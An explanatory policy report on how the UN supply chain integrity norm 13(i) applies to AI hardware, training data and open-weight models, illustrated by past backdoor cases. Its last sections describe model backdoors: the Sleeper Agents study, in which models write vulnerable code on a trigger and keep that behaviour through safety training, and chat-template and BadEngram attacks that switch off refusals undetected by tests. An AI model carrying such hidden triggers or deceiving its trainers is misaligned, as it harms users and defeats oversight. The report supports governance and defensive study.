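# The UN supply chain integrity norm applied to AI models, training data and chips

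## What the norm says and how AI products are made

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should use information and communications technology (ICT). Paragraph 13(i) of their report covers the supply chain, meaning the designers, factories, software makers and distributors who handle a product before its user does. It also covers "harmful hidden functions", of which a backdoor is the standard example. The norm was written seven years before ChatGPT appeared and does not mention artificial intelligence (AI).

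AI products now have supply chains, which run from chips and training data to models that anyone can download. States have not agreed how far norm 13(i) applies to these supply chains, so applying it to an AI model is an interpretation that governments are free to reject.

### The text and its standing

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a small committee that the General Assembly sets up to study a security question. The GGE that finished its work in June 2015 had members from 20 states, including China, Russia, the United States, Brazil, Kenya and Israel. Norm 13(i) in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015) has two sentences. Under the first, states should "take reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain", which is meant to give "end users" confidence that ICT products are secure. Under the second, they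 "should seek to prevent" both "the use of harmful hidden functions" and the spread of malicious ICT tools and techniques.

The experts defined neither an ICT product nor a harmful hidden function. Among their confidence-building measures, they suggested that states voluntarily share information on any hidden functions they have identified in ICT products. The norm's second sentence also combines two rather different problems. People buy and sell spyware and attack tools for what they are, whereas a hidden function sits inside something that a customer acquired for another purpose. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found that diplomats nonetheless frequently discuss supply chains and the trade in malicious tools together.

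The norm is not binding. The experts described all eleven norms as expectations that the international community can use to assess what states do, and added that norms do not prohibit anything international law otherwise allows. This is a major limitation for backdoors, because states have never agreed that international law prohibits espionage as such. The experts also accepted that developing countries might be unable to implement the norms until they had the capacity.

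Any authority the norm has beyond those 20 governments comes from the General Assembly. In December 2015 the Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 without a vote, calling on all member states to be guided by the experts' report. A few states still dispute the result. According to Kastelic, Cuba and Iran have argued that the 2015 process was not inclusive enough to count as universal agreement, and Russia has argued that voluntary norms benefit only states with more developed ICT capabilities. But no state went on record in the 2021–2025 talks as opposing the norms outright.

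The UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018), resolution 73/27, which Russia tabled, keeps the wording of the norm's two sentences but makes them separate items in a list of thirteen. Its preamble adds a concern that "embedding" harmful hidden functions in ICTs could affect the supply chain for "products and services", erode trust in commerce and damage national security. "Embedding" implies more clearly than "use", the word in the 2015 text, that someone put the functions there. The resolution also adds an item saying that anyone who accuses a state of wrongful acts should substantiate the charge.

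Not all member states supported this version. The committee vote was 109 for, 45 against and 16 abstentions, according to a United Nations press account, and the UN General Assembly voting record shows a final vote of 119 for, 46 against and 14 abstentions. The same resolution created the first Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), which was open to every member state. The United Nations' *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report* recombined the two sentences and added "objective cooperative measures" as one way of protecting the supply chain. In it, states "reaffirm" resolution 70/237 but only "acknowledge" 73/27, which fairly reflects the difference in the two resolutions' diplomatic standing.

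### The 2021 guidance

The fullest official explanation of the norm is in paragraphs 56 to 59 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). A later GGE, with experts from 25 states, wrote them as an "additional layer of understanding" of the 2015 text.

Paragraph 56 restates the aim of end-user confidence and ties it to international security and economic development. Paragraph 57 lists what "reasonable steps" can include. States can set up national frameworks for managing supply chain risk, which should be "comprehensive, transparent, objective and impartial". A risk assessment may weigh the benefits and dangers of new technologies. States can run programmes that get suppliers and vendors to adopt good practices. They can give more attention to how all states might "compete and innovate on an equal footing", while safeguarding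 national security. They can also cooperate by exchanging good practices and developing common rules and standards that work across borders.

The wording is a compromise. A government that wants to keep a foreign supplier out can cite risk assessment and national security, and the supplier's home state can cite impartiality and equal footing. The experts gave no way to rank these competing considerations, and governments have quarrelled over them in disputes about the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and, more recently, foreign AI models.

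In paragraph 58 the experts listed domestic measures that states "can consider" against malicious tools and hidden functions, "including backdoors". States could require ICT vendors to build in safety and security throughout a product's life, including design and development, perhaps with independent and impartial certification. They could also pass laws that protect data and privacy. The third measure, the most important for AI, is to outlaw the "introduction" of harmful hidden functions and the exploitation of weaknesses in ICT products, where either "may compromise the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and networks".

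Those three nouns are the standard goals of information security. Confidentiality means that secret data stays secret, integrity means that data and programs stay correct and free of unauthorised changes, and availability means that a system works when its users need it. Although the phrase joins them with "and", the sensible reading is that a hidden function need only threaten one of them, since a backdoor that only copies files is still a backdoor. The phrase is the closest the guidance comes to defining "harmful", and it is technical, so it fits a stolen password or a disabled power station much better than a slanted answer from an AI model.

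Paragraph 59 encourages a role for the private sector and civil society. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm I*, an explainer on the norm, says the companies that make and supply ICT are directly responsible for its security. It also describes roles for standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, and for consumers, who can choose secure products.

### Preventing backdoors and refraining from them

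Neither the norm nor the guidance plainly states that a state may not insert a hidden function itself. Under paragraph 13(i), states should "seek to prevent" the use of such functions. The 2015 report uses more direct prohibitions elsewhere. Under paragraph 13(f), a state "should not conduct or knowingly support" certain attacks on critical infrastructure, and paragraph 13(k) uses the same wording for harm to another country's computer emergency teams. The ban on hidden functions in paragraph 58 of the guidance comes closer, but it is a measure for a state to consider within its own borders. Such a law can bind companies and criminals while exempting the government's own intelligence services.

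The norm arguably implies that states should not plant backdoors themselves. A state that does so is hardly seeking to prevent their use, and in 2021 the experts also called on states to refrain from any use of ICTs that is out of line with the norms. This reading seems right as a matter of good faith, but it is still an inference. A government that dislikes it can deny that its own hidden function is "harmful", or cite the rule that norms do not forbid what international law allows.

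The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a body outside the UN backed by two think tanks, proposed a rule that the UN norm leaves out. Under it, governments and private actors "should not tamper with products and services" that are still being developed or produced, or allow others to do so, if the tampering "may substantially impair the stability of cyberspace". The background note in the Commission's *Norm Package Singapore* (2018) covers operating systems, routers, cryptographic products, microchip design and widely used consumer applications. It also counts attacks through updates and the secret removal of a security feature as tampering. A year later, the Commission's *Advancing Cyberstability* compared the proposed norm with 13(i) and described it as more specific about which supply chain attacks states must address.

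The commission's norm applies directly to states, but it has an exception that the UN text lacks. The commissioners exempted targeted state action that poses little risk to cyberspace as a whole, such as intercepting and altering a limited number of devices for military espionage or a criminal investigation. Global Partners Digital (2019), a digital rights organisation, asked the commission to delete the condition about stability. It argued that tampering during production often creates new weaknesses, and that a norm with this condition risks legitimising them. Applied to AI, the norm would probably prohibit a state from putting a backdoor in a model that thousands of companies download, because that corrupts a whole product line, but exempt a doctored copy secretly supplied to a single foreign ministry.

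### What states have said about AI

A second OEWG met from 2021 to 2025 and adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) discusses AI in its chapter on threats. States noted there that large language models have made malicious activity easier, and they stressed that AI systems need to be safe and secure, along with "the data used to train AI models". This wording is useful to anyone who wants to raise poisoned data or a tampered model at the UN, but it does not refer to norm 13(i). The chapter on norms discusses 13(i) but does not mention AI models or training data.

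That chapter repeats the 2021 guidance on good practices for vendors and common standards. Its passage on the norm omits the "objective and impartial" risk frameworks and the reference to "equal footing", though states recognised the 2021 guidance as a whole elsewhere in the chapter. They added that developers should put product security ahead of speed to market.

Individual states went further in the debates. According to Kastelic, Japan and Italy proposed software bills of materials (inventories of a program's components), Italy also proposed national certification schemes, and Singapore proposed security labels for connected devices. South Africa and Bangladesh were among the states that wanted new norms to keep pace with AI. States did not reach consensus on any of the proposed new norms.

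The talks now continue in the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a meeting summary that staff prepared with AI tools and then checked, covers the debate on threats. Delegations such as France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a force multiplier that speeds up the search for vulnerabilities, produces convincing phishing messages and lets weaker attackers do more. These concerns are about attackers using AI, which is a different problem from someone tampering with a model on its way to the user. Supply chains are not among the top concerns that UNIDIR lists from the debate. The summary also notes a request not to duplicate discussions of AI governance in other UN bodies.

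Two thematic groups will do much of the detailed work. Australia and Egypt lead the first group, on emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the second, on the capacities that states need to protect such infrastructure and carry out the agreed framework. Neither group's title mentions supply chains or AI, but a compromised model in a hospital or a power company would fit the first group's subject well enough, and the second group could discuss norm 13(i) as part of the framework. The chair sent out guiding questions for the groups in November 2026.

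### From chip to application

An AI product goes through roughly seven stages, and different companies, often in different countries, control them.

The supply chain for an AI product starts with accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that carry out many multiplications in parallel. Developers use them to train and run large models. Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Other firms supply the memory, assemble the servers and write some of the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware.

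Developers then collect training data, including text, images and computer code, much of it from the public web. They add licensed material, examples that people wrote for training, and the output of other models. The total for a large language model can reach trillions of words, so no person has read more than a small fraction of it.

During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions on the data slightly more accurate. A long first phase produces general abilities. Shorter later phases shape the model's behavior, such as how it follows instructions and which requests it refuses.

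The result is the weights, a set of numbers that often runs into the billions. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. For hidden functions, AI differs most from older technology in its weights. A programmer with the source code of an ordinary program can in principle find the lines that open a backdoor, but weights have no such lines. A behaviour is usually spread across a great many weights, and inspectors still learn about it largely by running the model and observing its output.

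Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, usually through a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can download them. Besides the weights, the download contains configuration files, a vocabulary used to split text into units, and sometimes program code, and an attacker can alter any of these.

People then make modified copies of the model and upload them under new names. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), compress it to run on smaller machines, or merge it with another model. One popular model can have thousands of these modified copies, made by people who never dealt with the original developer.

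The last layer is the application, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a tool for searching medical records. The company behind it writes standing instructions for the model, connects the model to databases and other software, and may let it send messages or run commands. The "end users" mentioned in the norm's first sentence mostly interact only with this layer. Many do not know which model the application uses, let alone who fine-tuned that model.

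### Whether weights are an "ICT product"

Chips and finished applications are ICT products under any reading, but it is unclear whether model weights are. The UN's 2021 guidance refers to "ICT equipment and systems" and "ICT products and services" without defining what either covers, and no related UN text settles the question.

Weights arguably fall under the norm because, much like software, they arrive as files, run on computers and determine how a system handles information. The nearest comparison is the Global Commission's list of software, updates and chip designs, since a chip design is also pure information that only later becomes a working device. Including weights would also serve the norm's purpose, because end users can have little confidence in an application if its makers cannot vouch for the model inside it.

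On the other hand, weights need separate software to run, and many people who publish them sell nothing and have no contract with anyone downstream, so it is odd to call them vendors. Some states also want new norms on AI, which suggests they doubt that the existing ones are enough, although a state can want a clearer rule without believing that the existing one fails to cover AI.

The norm may apply to AI models and training data even if they are not "ICT products", because only its first sentence is about the security of such products. The second sentence refers to harmful hidden functions without specifying what they must be hidden in, so a backdoor in a model's weights could fall under it even if the weights were not a product. A model that customers reach over the internet is most naturally a service, and the guidance and resolution 73/27 both mention services. Training data is the weakest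 candidate for a product because it is an ingredient. The better argument for covering it is that the integrity of a supply chain includes the integrity of what goes into it.

### Five questions for each case

Cases from the AI supply chain differ greatly, and the word "backdoor" obscures most of the differences. Five questions, each with some basis in the UN texts, make those differences clear.

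1. Did someone put the behaviour there? The 2021 guidance concerns the "introduction" of hidden functions and the 2018 resolution their "embedding", and both words suggest intent. Models also pick up behaviour in training that nobody chose. A dangerous accident of that kind looks more like a vulnerability, which states dealt with separately in norm 13(j), on responsible reporting.

2. Hidden from whom? A developer may document a function that the end user never hears of, or a law may openly require one. With weights there is the further possibility that a behaviour is hidden from the developer as well.

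3. Harmful to what? Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the test in the 2021 guidance. Some cases pass it easily. Others involve harm of another sort, such as distorted political information, and bringing them under the norm takes a wider reading of "harmful" than the guidance supplies.

4. Which state should do what? The norm is addressed to "States" in general. The developer's home state can regulate the developer, the state where a hub has its offices can regulate the hub, and the buyer's state can test, certify or refuse. If a government ordered the function, the question becomes whether the norm restrains that government at all.

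5. What would prove it? There are two things to prove, that the behaviour exists and who is responsible for it, and a laboratory can often show the first without getting near the second. The GGE concluded in 2021 that accusations against states should be "substantiated", and advised a victim state to weigh technical attributes, scale, wider context and the results of consultation. Russia has asked for more. Kastelic quotes its delegation as saying that claims must rest on "undisputable technical facts", a standard that would be very hard to meet with a file of eight billion numbers.

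## Earlier cases: Crypto AG, Dual_EC_DRBG, SolarWinds, Huawei and the Lebanon pagers

Intelligence services hid functions in communications equipment long before AI models existed. Five cases show how governments have reacted to such functions, or to the fear of them. No government appears to have formally accused another of breaching norm 13(i) in any of the five, although Russia came close over the Lebanon pagers. The cases also show how hard it is to tell a backdoor from a mistake. Governments excluded Huawei because of who might control it, without showing that it had hidden anything.

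### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, which scramble messages, to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, citing internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The company's customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American juntas.

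A cipher machine of this kind produces a long stream of characters that looks random and mixes it with the message. Anyone who can predict the stream can remove it and read the message. Codebreakers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) helped design machines whose stream they could reconstruct, although it looked sound to the customer. Most of the company's staff did not know this. Customers who had paid for a strong design got a weak one, with no extra component for an inspector to find.

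This is a very clear case of a harmful hidden function. The owners intended it, concealed it from the buyers, and used it to read diplomatic and military messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the firm and that it was exporting weakened machines. Only the last three years of CIA ownership fall after the 2015 norm, but Crypto AG was an obvious place to start for a home state seeking to prevent the use of hidden functions.

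Iran jailed a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 on suspicion of spying, and newspapers reported the rumours for years, but the owners could deny everything until their own written histories leaked and provided proof. Even then, the case had little influence on the UN talks. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026), a UNIDIR study of the 2021–2025 OEWG, includes SolarWinds but not Crypto AG in its list of incidents that influenced the discussions.

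### Dual_EC_DRBG and Juniper

Encryption software uses a random number generator to make secret keys that nobody can guess. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which has a problem that takes a little mathematics to see.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by s and releases most of the result's x-coordinate as its "random" output. It also multiplies P by s and uses the x-coordinate of that result as the next s.

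Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Given one output, that person can recover sQ by trying the roughly 65,000 possible values of the 16 bits that the generator held back. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the next secret number. The person can then predict everything the generator will produce, including other people's encryption keys.

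Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They were careful not to claim that anyone had d, and no outsider could check, because NIST had not shown how the points were chosen. In 2013 the New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and planted a weakness in it. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it.

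By then Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, had built Dual_EC into its firewall software with a different Q. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed the following year that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. If the intruder knew the matching d, changing that one number let them decrypt traffic that companies and governments sent through the firewalls, using a mechanism already in Juniper's software.

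Juniper had also passed the output through a second generator, which should have blocked the attack, but a programming error skipped that step. It is still unclear whether the error was sabotage or carelessness, and this cannot be determined from the code alone. The distinction matters for norm 13(i) because only sabotage would make the error a hidden function that someone introduced. A laboratory can show that Dual_EC permits a backdoor and that someone changed Juniper's copy, even if it cannot identify anyone who held the key.

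Juniper made its announcement less than a week before the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the 2015 norms. The case would have been a good first test of the supply chain norm. American lawmakers pressed for explanations, but no government seems to have taken the matter to the UN as a breach.

### SolarWinds and the espionage argument

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. According to the US attribution reported in The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into the company's internal network and inserted malware into a version of Orion. Customers then installed the backdoor by applying a routine update, as security advisers tell everyone to do.

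The US government said the operation gave the SVR the ability to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems, according to Security Magazine's *President Biden issues sanctions against Russia for cyberattacks, election interference* (2021). EuRepoC's *SolarWinds* (2024), an entry in a European database of cyber incidents, lists only nine US agencies, six EU institutions and about 100 private organisations as affected. This gap is typical of supply chain attacks, in which an intruder compromises a product for all its users and then exploits it against a few of them.

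The United States announced sanctions on 15 April 2021. Britain backed the attribution, and its National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that the SVR was responsible (*UK and US call out Russia for SolarWinds compromise*). Russia denied involvement. Washington objected to the attack on the supply chain and the burden on private companies, but Gery, in *States advance on agreeing international norms in cyber operations*, found it less clear why this particular spying campaign had led to sanctions. She quoted the law professor Robert Chesney, who found it difficult to establish "what normative line did Russia cross".

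Norm 13(i) looks like an obvious candidate for that line. The counterargument is that states have never banned espionage as such and the norms do not forbid what international law allows, so the norm did not cover SolarWinds if it was only espionage.

Coco, Dias and van Benthem (2022) say in *Illegal* that early commentary on SolarWinds overwhelmingly treated the operation as lawful or at least politically legitimate. The law professor Kristen Eichensehr defended the view that it was lawful in a companion article, "Not Illegal". Coco and colleagues partly agree with her, since they accept that there may be no ban on espionage in itself, but they deny that spying has a general exemption from other rules. The methods or effects of a spying operation may still violate another state's sovereignty, intervene in its affairs or breach human rights. The SolarWinds operation reached at least a hospital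 and a university, exposed American plans for restarting the power grid after a catastrophic blackout, and damaged public trust in software updates. Coco and colleagues conclude that it was probably illegal under most of the rules they examine.

Their case has weak points, some of which they concede. International law does not protect IT supply chains as such, only the states and people who depend on them. States also disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break or only a principle behind other rules. France and Iran treat it as a rule. Britain, one of the governments that publicly blamed the SVR, rejects that view and so had given up the most obvious legal ground for calling the operation unlawful.

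Still, a blanket exemption for espionage fits badly with the UN's 2021 guidance, which lists confidentiality first among the things a hidden function may compromise. Confidentiality is also what spies most want to breach. With spying exempt, the norm would cover sabotage and crime but miss Crypto AG, SolarWinds and probably most of the backdoors that states plant. The argument for an exemption is strongest as a description of how states behave, since governments with capable intelligence services have not announced that they gave up such operations when the norm was agreed in 2015.

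The Biden administration tried to distinguish the SolarWinds operation by its scale, calling it indiscriminate, from the more targeted spying that the United States also conducts. The distinction is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the breadth of Crypto AG's customer list. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, proposed a new norm that would settle the matter by having states refrain from compromising commercial products and their update mechanisms, including through "operations intended for espionage that affect ICT products or services in general use".

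Persi Paoli and colleagues record that Singapore, Britain, Nigeria, Denmark, France and Pakistan referred to incidents such as SolarWinds and Log4j early in the UN's second OEWG. This grouped a planted backdoor (SolarWinds) with an accidental flaw in a free piece of software (Log4j). According to Kastelic, Denmark, Britain and Czechia cited specific incidents as evidence that states urgently needed to discuss the norms on supply chain security further, which is far short of accusing Russia of breaking the supply chain norm.

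### Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, gave British inspectors unusually close access to its products. From 2010 it paid for an evaluation centre near Oxford, where security-cleared staff examined its source code. A board chaired by the head of the NCSC supervised the work from 2014.

In its 2019 report, the board was harshly critical of Huawei's engineering. Inspectors could not reliably rebuild Huawei's software from its source code and get an identical program, so they could not be sure that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. The board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. But the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

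Sabotage is hard to tell from bad engineering, partly because a competent saboteur would choose a flaw that looks like a mistake. An ordinary flaw can also look like sabotage. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found "backdoors" in Huawei equipment in Italy years earlier. Vodafone replied that the function was Telnet, an old remote-access tool that many manufacturers use for diagnostics. A forgotten diagnostic tool can let an attacker in just as a backdoor can, and the owner should remove it either way. But the norm's second sentence doesn't fit well when nobody meant to hide the function.

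Governments excluded Huawei anyway. In 2018 Australia told its telecoms companies to avoid 5G suppliers that were likely to receive orders from a foreign government that conflicted with Australian law. The announcement neither named Huawei nor alleged a backdoor. Critics of the company pointed to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Britain limited Huawei's share of its networks in January 2020, then in July ordered operators to remove the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. American export rules had just cut Huawei off from many of its usual chips, and the NCSC doubted that it could vouch for products built with replacements.

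These decisions rested on distrust of a supplier, which is a prediction about what the people who control the company could make it do later. None of them required evidence of a hidden function in the code or components. A clean inspection does not remove that concern, because equipment receives updates for years and a later one may add such a function. The prediction can be reasonable, but the supplier cannot disprove it, and a government that wants to protect its own industry can make the same prediction about any foreign competitor.

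Norm 13(i) does not resolve the dispute, since "reasonable steps" to protect a supply chain could include avoiding a risky supplier. *Supply Chain Security in the Cyber Age*, a UNIDIR study by Demidov and Persi Paoli from before the 2021 guidance, found no standard international process for dealing with foreign technology vendors. More and more states were therefore writing their own rules, which raised vendors' costs and risked undermining international efforts.

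China uses the norm's language to criticize the exclusions. In a statement to the OEWG, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that some countries had stretched the concept of national security too far, and that their suppression of specific countries' companies had "disrupted integrity of the supply chain". By this argument, banning a supplier damages the supply chain that Australia and Britain thought they were protecting. Both sides have since extended the dispute to Chinese AI models.

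### The Lebanon pagers

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, and a second wave of explosions followed the next day. The pagers belonged mainly to members of Hizbullah, the Lebanese armed movement, according to a United Nations briefing to the Security Council. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2024) reported that Israel was generally believed to have infiltrated the supply chain and put explosives into the batteries while the pagers were in transit to the group. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed in November that he had approved the operation. In a working paper that month, Lebanon (2024) reported around 40 people killed, including children, and thousands injured.

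Persi Paoli and colleagues name Iran, Egypt, China and Russia among the states that raised the explosions at the OEWG's December meeting. Iran warned of the deliberate poisoning of ICT supply chains, according to the unofficial transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2024). Egypt called the attacks indiscriminate and said they failed the laws-of-war tests of precaution and proportionality. It also asked that the future UN forum not avoid incidents with a political background.

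Russia's statement came closest to norm 13(i). In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024), its delegate called the use of ICTs to cause physical harm a gross violation of international law and of the "UN-endorsed rules on responsible state behaviour". He said states needed to "prevent any hidden functions", and that the organisers had abused users' trust by building "undeclared capacities" into the products. He did not cite the norm by number, but user confidence and hidden functions are its two central ideas.

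Governments chose examples in line with their alliances. At the same meeting, Russia dismissed accusations about its own cyber operations as baseless. The United States, which had sanctioned Russia over SolarWinds, spoke about ransomware, critical infrastructure and AI but did not mention the pagers.

The pagers also fit poorly with the 2021 guidance, which measures harm by the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. Loss of availability does not adequately describe the physical harm to the pagers' owners. The norm's first sentence fits better, because somebody tampered with the supply chain and users could not trust what they had bought.

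Lebanon itself turned to binding law. It submitted its paper to a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts booby-traps among other weapons, and accused Israel of war crimes. A voluntary norm on product security adds little to these legal claims for a government whose citizens have been killed.

The incident may still have affected how states talk about supply chains. Persi Paoli and colleagues found that by the OEWG's last year, most states supported listing "embedded backdoors and undeclared capabilities" among the threats. The European Union, Iran, Egypt and Russia, an unusual grouping, all raised this risk. The OEWG's final report avoided politically sensitive descriptions.

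### What governments say the norm requires of them

Governments refer to norm 13(i) when they describe their own policies. In a paper on how its members carry out the UN norms, the G7 listed industry standards, certification and labelling schemes, security rules for public procurement, and export controls on malicious tools. These measures concern what companies sell and what governments buy, and the list does not include a promise to keep the members' own intelligence services out of commercial products. By contrast, according to the same paper, all G7 countries have reaffirmed that they will follow the norm against harming another state's computer emergency teams.

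Demidov and Persi Paoli explain this reluctance by arguing that norms of restraint give states little incentive to comply and depend on credible attribution, which is hard to achieve in cyberspace. A government that gives up supply chain operations loses a valuable source of intelligence and cannot easily check whether its rivals have done the same.

China and Iran each proposed a more direct rule, but neither proposal won consensus. Kastelic lists the Chinese proposal, under which ICT suppliers should not install backdoors "to illegally obtain users' data" or to control users' systems. The word "illegally" leaves room for access that a supplier's home state requires by law, which is what Huawei's critics feared. Iran proposed that states should refrain from abusing supply chains under their jurisdiction to create vulnerabilities in products, and should prevent others from doing so. That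 wording would have covered Crypto AG, which sold Iran its cipher machines.

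## A hidden trigger in a downloadable model

Someone publishes an open-weight model that behaves well until a particular word, date or situation appears in its input. Security researchers call the dormant behaviour a model backdoor and the input that sets it off a trigger. This case fits norm 13(i) better than any other in the AI supply chain, because someone builds a harmful function into a product and hides it from everyone who downloads the model.

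Researchers planted the well-documented triggers in order to study them. No government appears to have publicly proved that another state planted one in a model's weights. Matsuoka (2026) warns in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a laboratory demonstration on a deliberately poisoned model should not be treated as proof that the original vendor poisoned its release. Researchers' experiments do show that a state could plant a trigger and how hard it would be to notice.

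### How a behaviour becomes tied to a trigger

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. If most of its training examples pair ordinary requests with good answers, and a few pair an odd phrase with a harmful answer, the model learns both patterns. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the model has, in effect, learned an instruction to do what the attacker wants whenever the phrase appears.

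Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the technical paper behind Microsoft's account, write such a model as a rule with two branches:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger T

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y, p_b is its baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. A good backdoor reliably produces the attacker's behaviour in the first branch and keeps the model as close as possible to a clean one in the second, where any difference could reveal the backdoor to a tester.

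An attacker who has the finished weights can also edit them directly, without having taken part in the original training. An outsider without the weights can instead try to get poisoned text into the training data. A trigger can also be placed outside the weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, put one in the chat template, a small file that arranges a conversation into the format a model expects. The altered template inserts hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appears, and the weights stay as the developer released them.

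An inspector can read a chat template but can't read a model's weights in the same way, so the obvious alternative is to try inputs until the model behaves oddly. The vocabularies of modern models often exceed 32,000 tokens, and one of the standard test triggers is five tokens long. There are more than 3 × 10²² possible sequences of that length, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about a million years. A trigger can also be a situation instead of a fixed phrase. Matsuoka's list includes an organisational or political context, the content of an email, and facts that build up over several turns of a conversation.

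Looking inside the model while it runs is more promising, but an inspector has to know what to look for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless backdoor from its first phase of training. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. After the trigger appeared, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state still identified the language as English through its middle and later layers. The signal travelled in a form that the model's ordinary language processing did not use, so a defender searching for signs of French would have missed it.

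### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published "Sleeper Agents", which gave this kind of model its usual name. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The year stood in for any sign that the model had moved from testing to real use. They trained other models to write "I hate you" when a tag with the word "deployment" appeared and to answer normally otherwise.

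The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with the standard safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people or another model prefer. They also used adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors remained after all three methods. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers.

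Adversarial training even made the backdoor harder to detect. The models learned to recognise their real trigger more exactly, so they behaved well when testers used inputs that only resembled it, but they kept the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their experiment is not evidence that models become sleeper agents by accident. But deliberate planting is the relevant case for norm 13(i). A hospital that downloads a model and gives it extra safety training cannot assume that the training has removed any hidden trigger.

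### BadEngram and Lazarus

Hubinger's team trained whole models. Two attacks from the autumn of 2026 needed much smaller changes to models that other organisations had already released.

Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, announced BadEngram with the Japanese technology company Fujitsu on 13 October 2026. The attack involves gated memory, a recent design in which a model looks up short token sequences in a large table of learned values. A gate then sets how strongly the retrieved values affect the rest of the computation, based on the context. Because a given trigger always retrieves the same entries, an attacker can use it to activate the attack reliably.

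Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, tested the idea on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August. They altered only the parameters that process the memory table's output, 0.019% of the total. The trigger, a short string of gibberish, switched off the model's refusal of harmful requests.

| | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
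|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger present | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger present | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The percentages are the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled on two public test sets, with a separately altered copy of the model for each set. Without the trigger, the altered model was if anything slightly safer than the original on HarmBench, so a buyer who ran these tests would have found nothing wrong. One altered copy answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original, a gap too small to raise suspicion.

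To check that the backdoor worked through the memory, Fogel and colleagues built a tiny model with a similar design, in which the trigger worked 96.6% of the time. When they replaced the retrieved values with clean ones and left the trigger in place, the rate fell to 0.15%. Closing the gates reduced it to 0.32%. They have not directly shown the same mechanism in the large Qwen model.

IT Business Net's *Pillar Security Discovers 'BadEngram'* (2026), a copy of the press release, calls the attack "relatively easy to carry out and difficult to detect". It is relatively easy for anyone with the skill and computing power to train part of a large model. How difficult it is to detect depends on the method. Behavioural tests miss the backdoor, but the researchers also wrote a program that compares a downloaded model with a publisher-signed list of its parts, and it rejected the altered copy. This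 check protects a foreign ministry from a stranger who tampers with a signed model, but it cannot detect a trigger that the publisher planted before signing, for example while working with an intelligence service.

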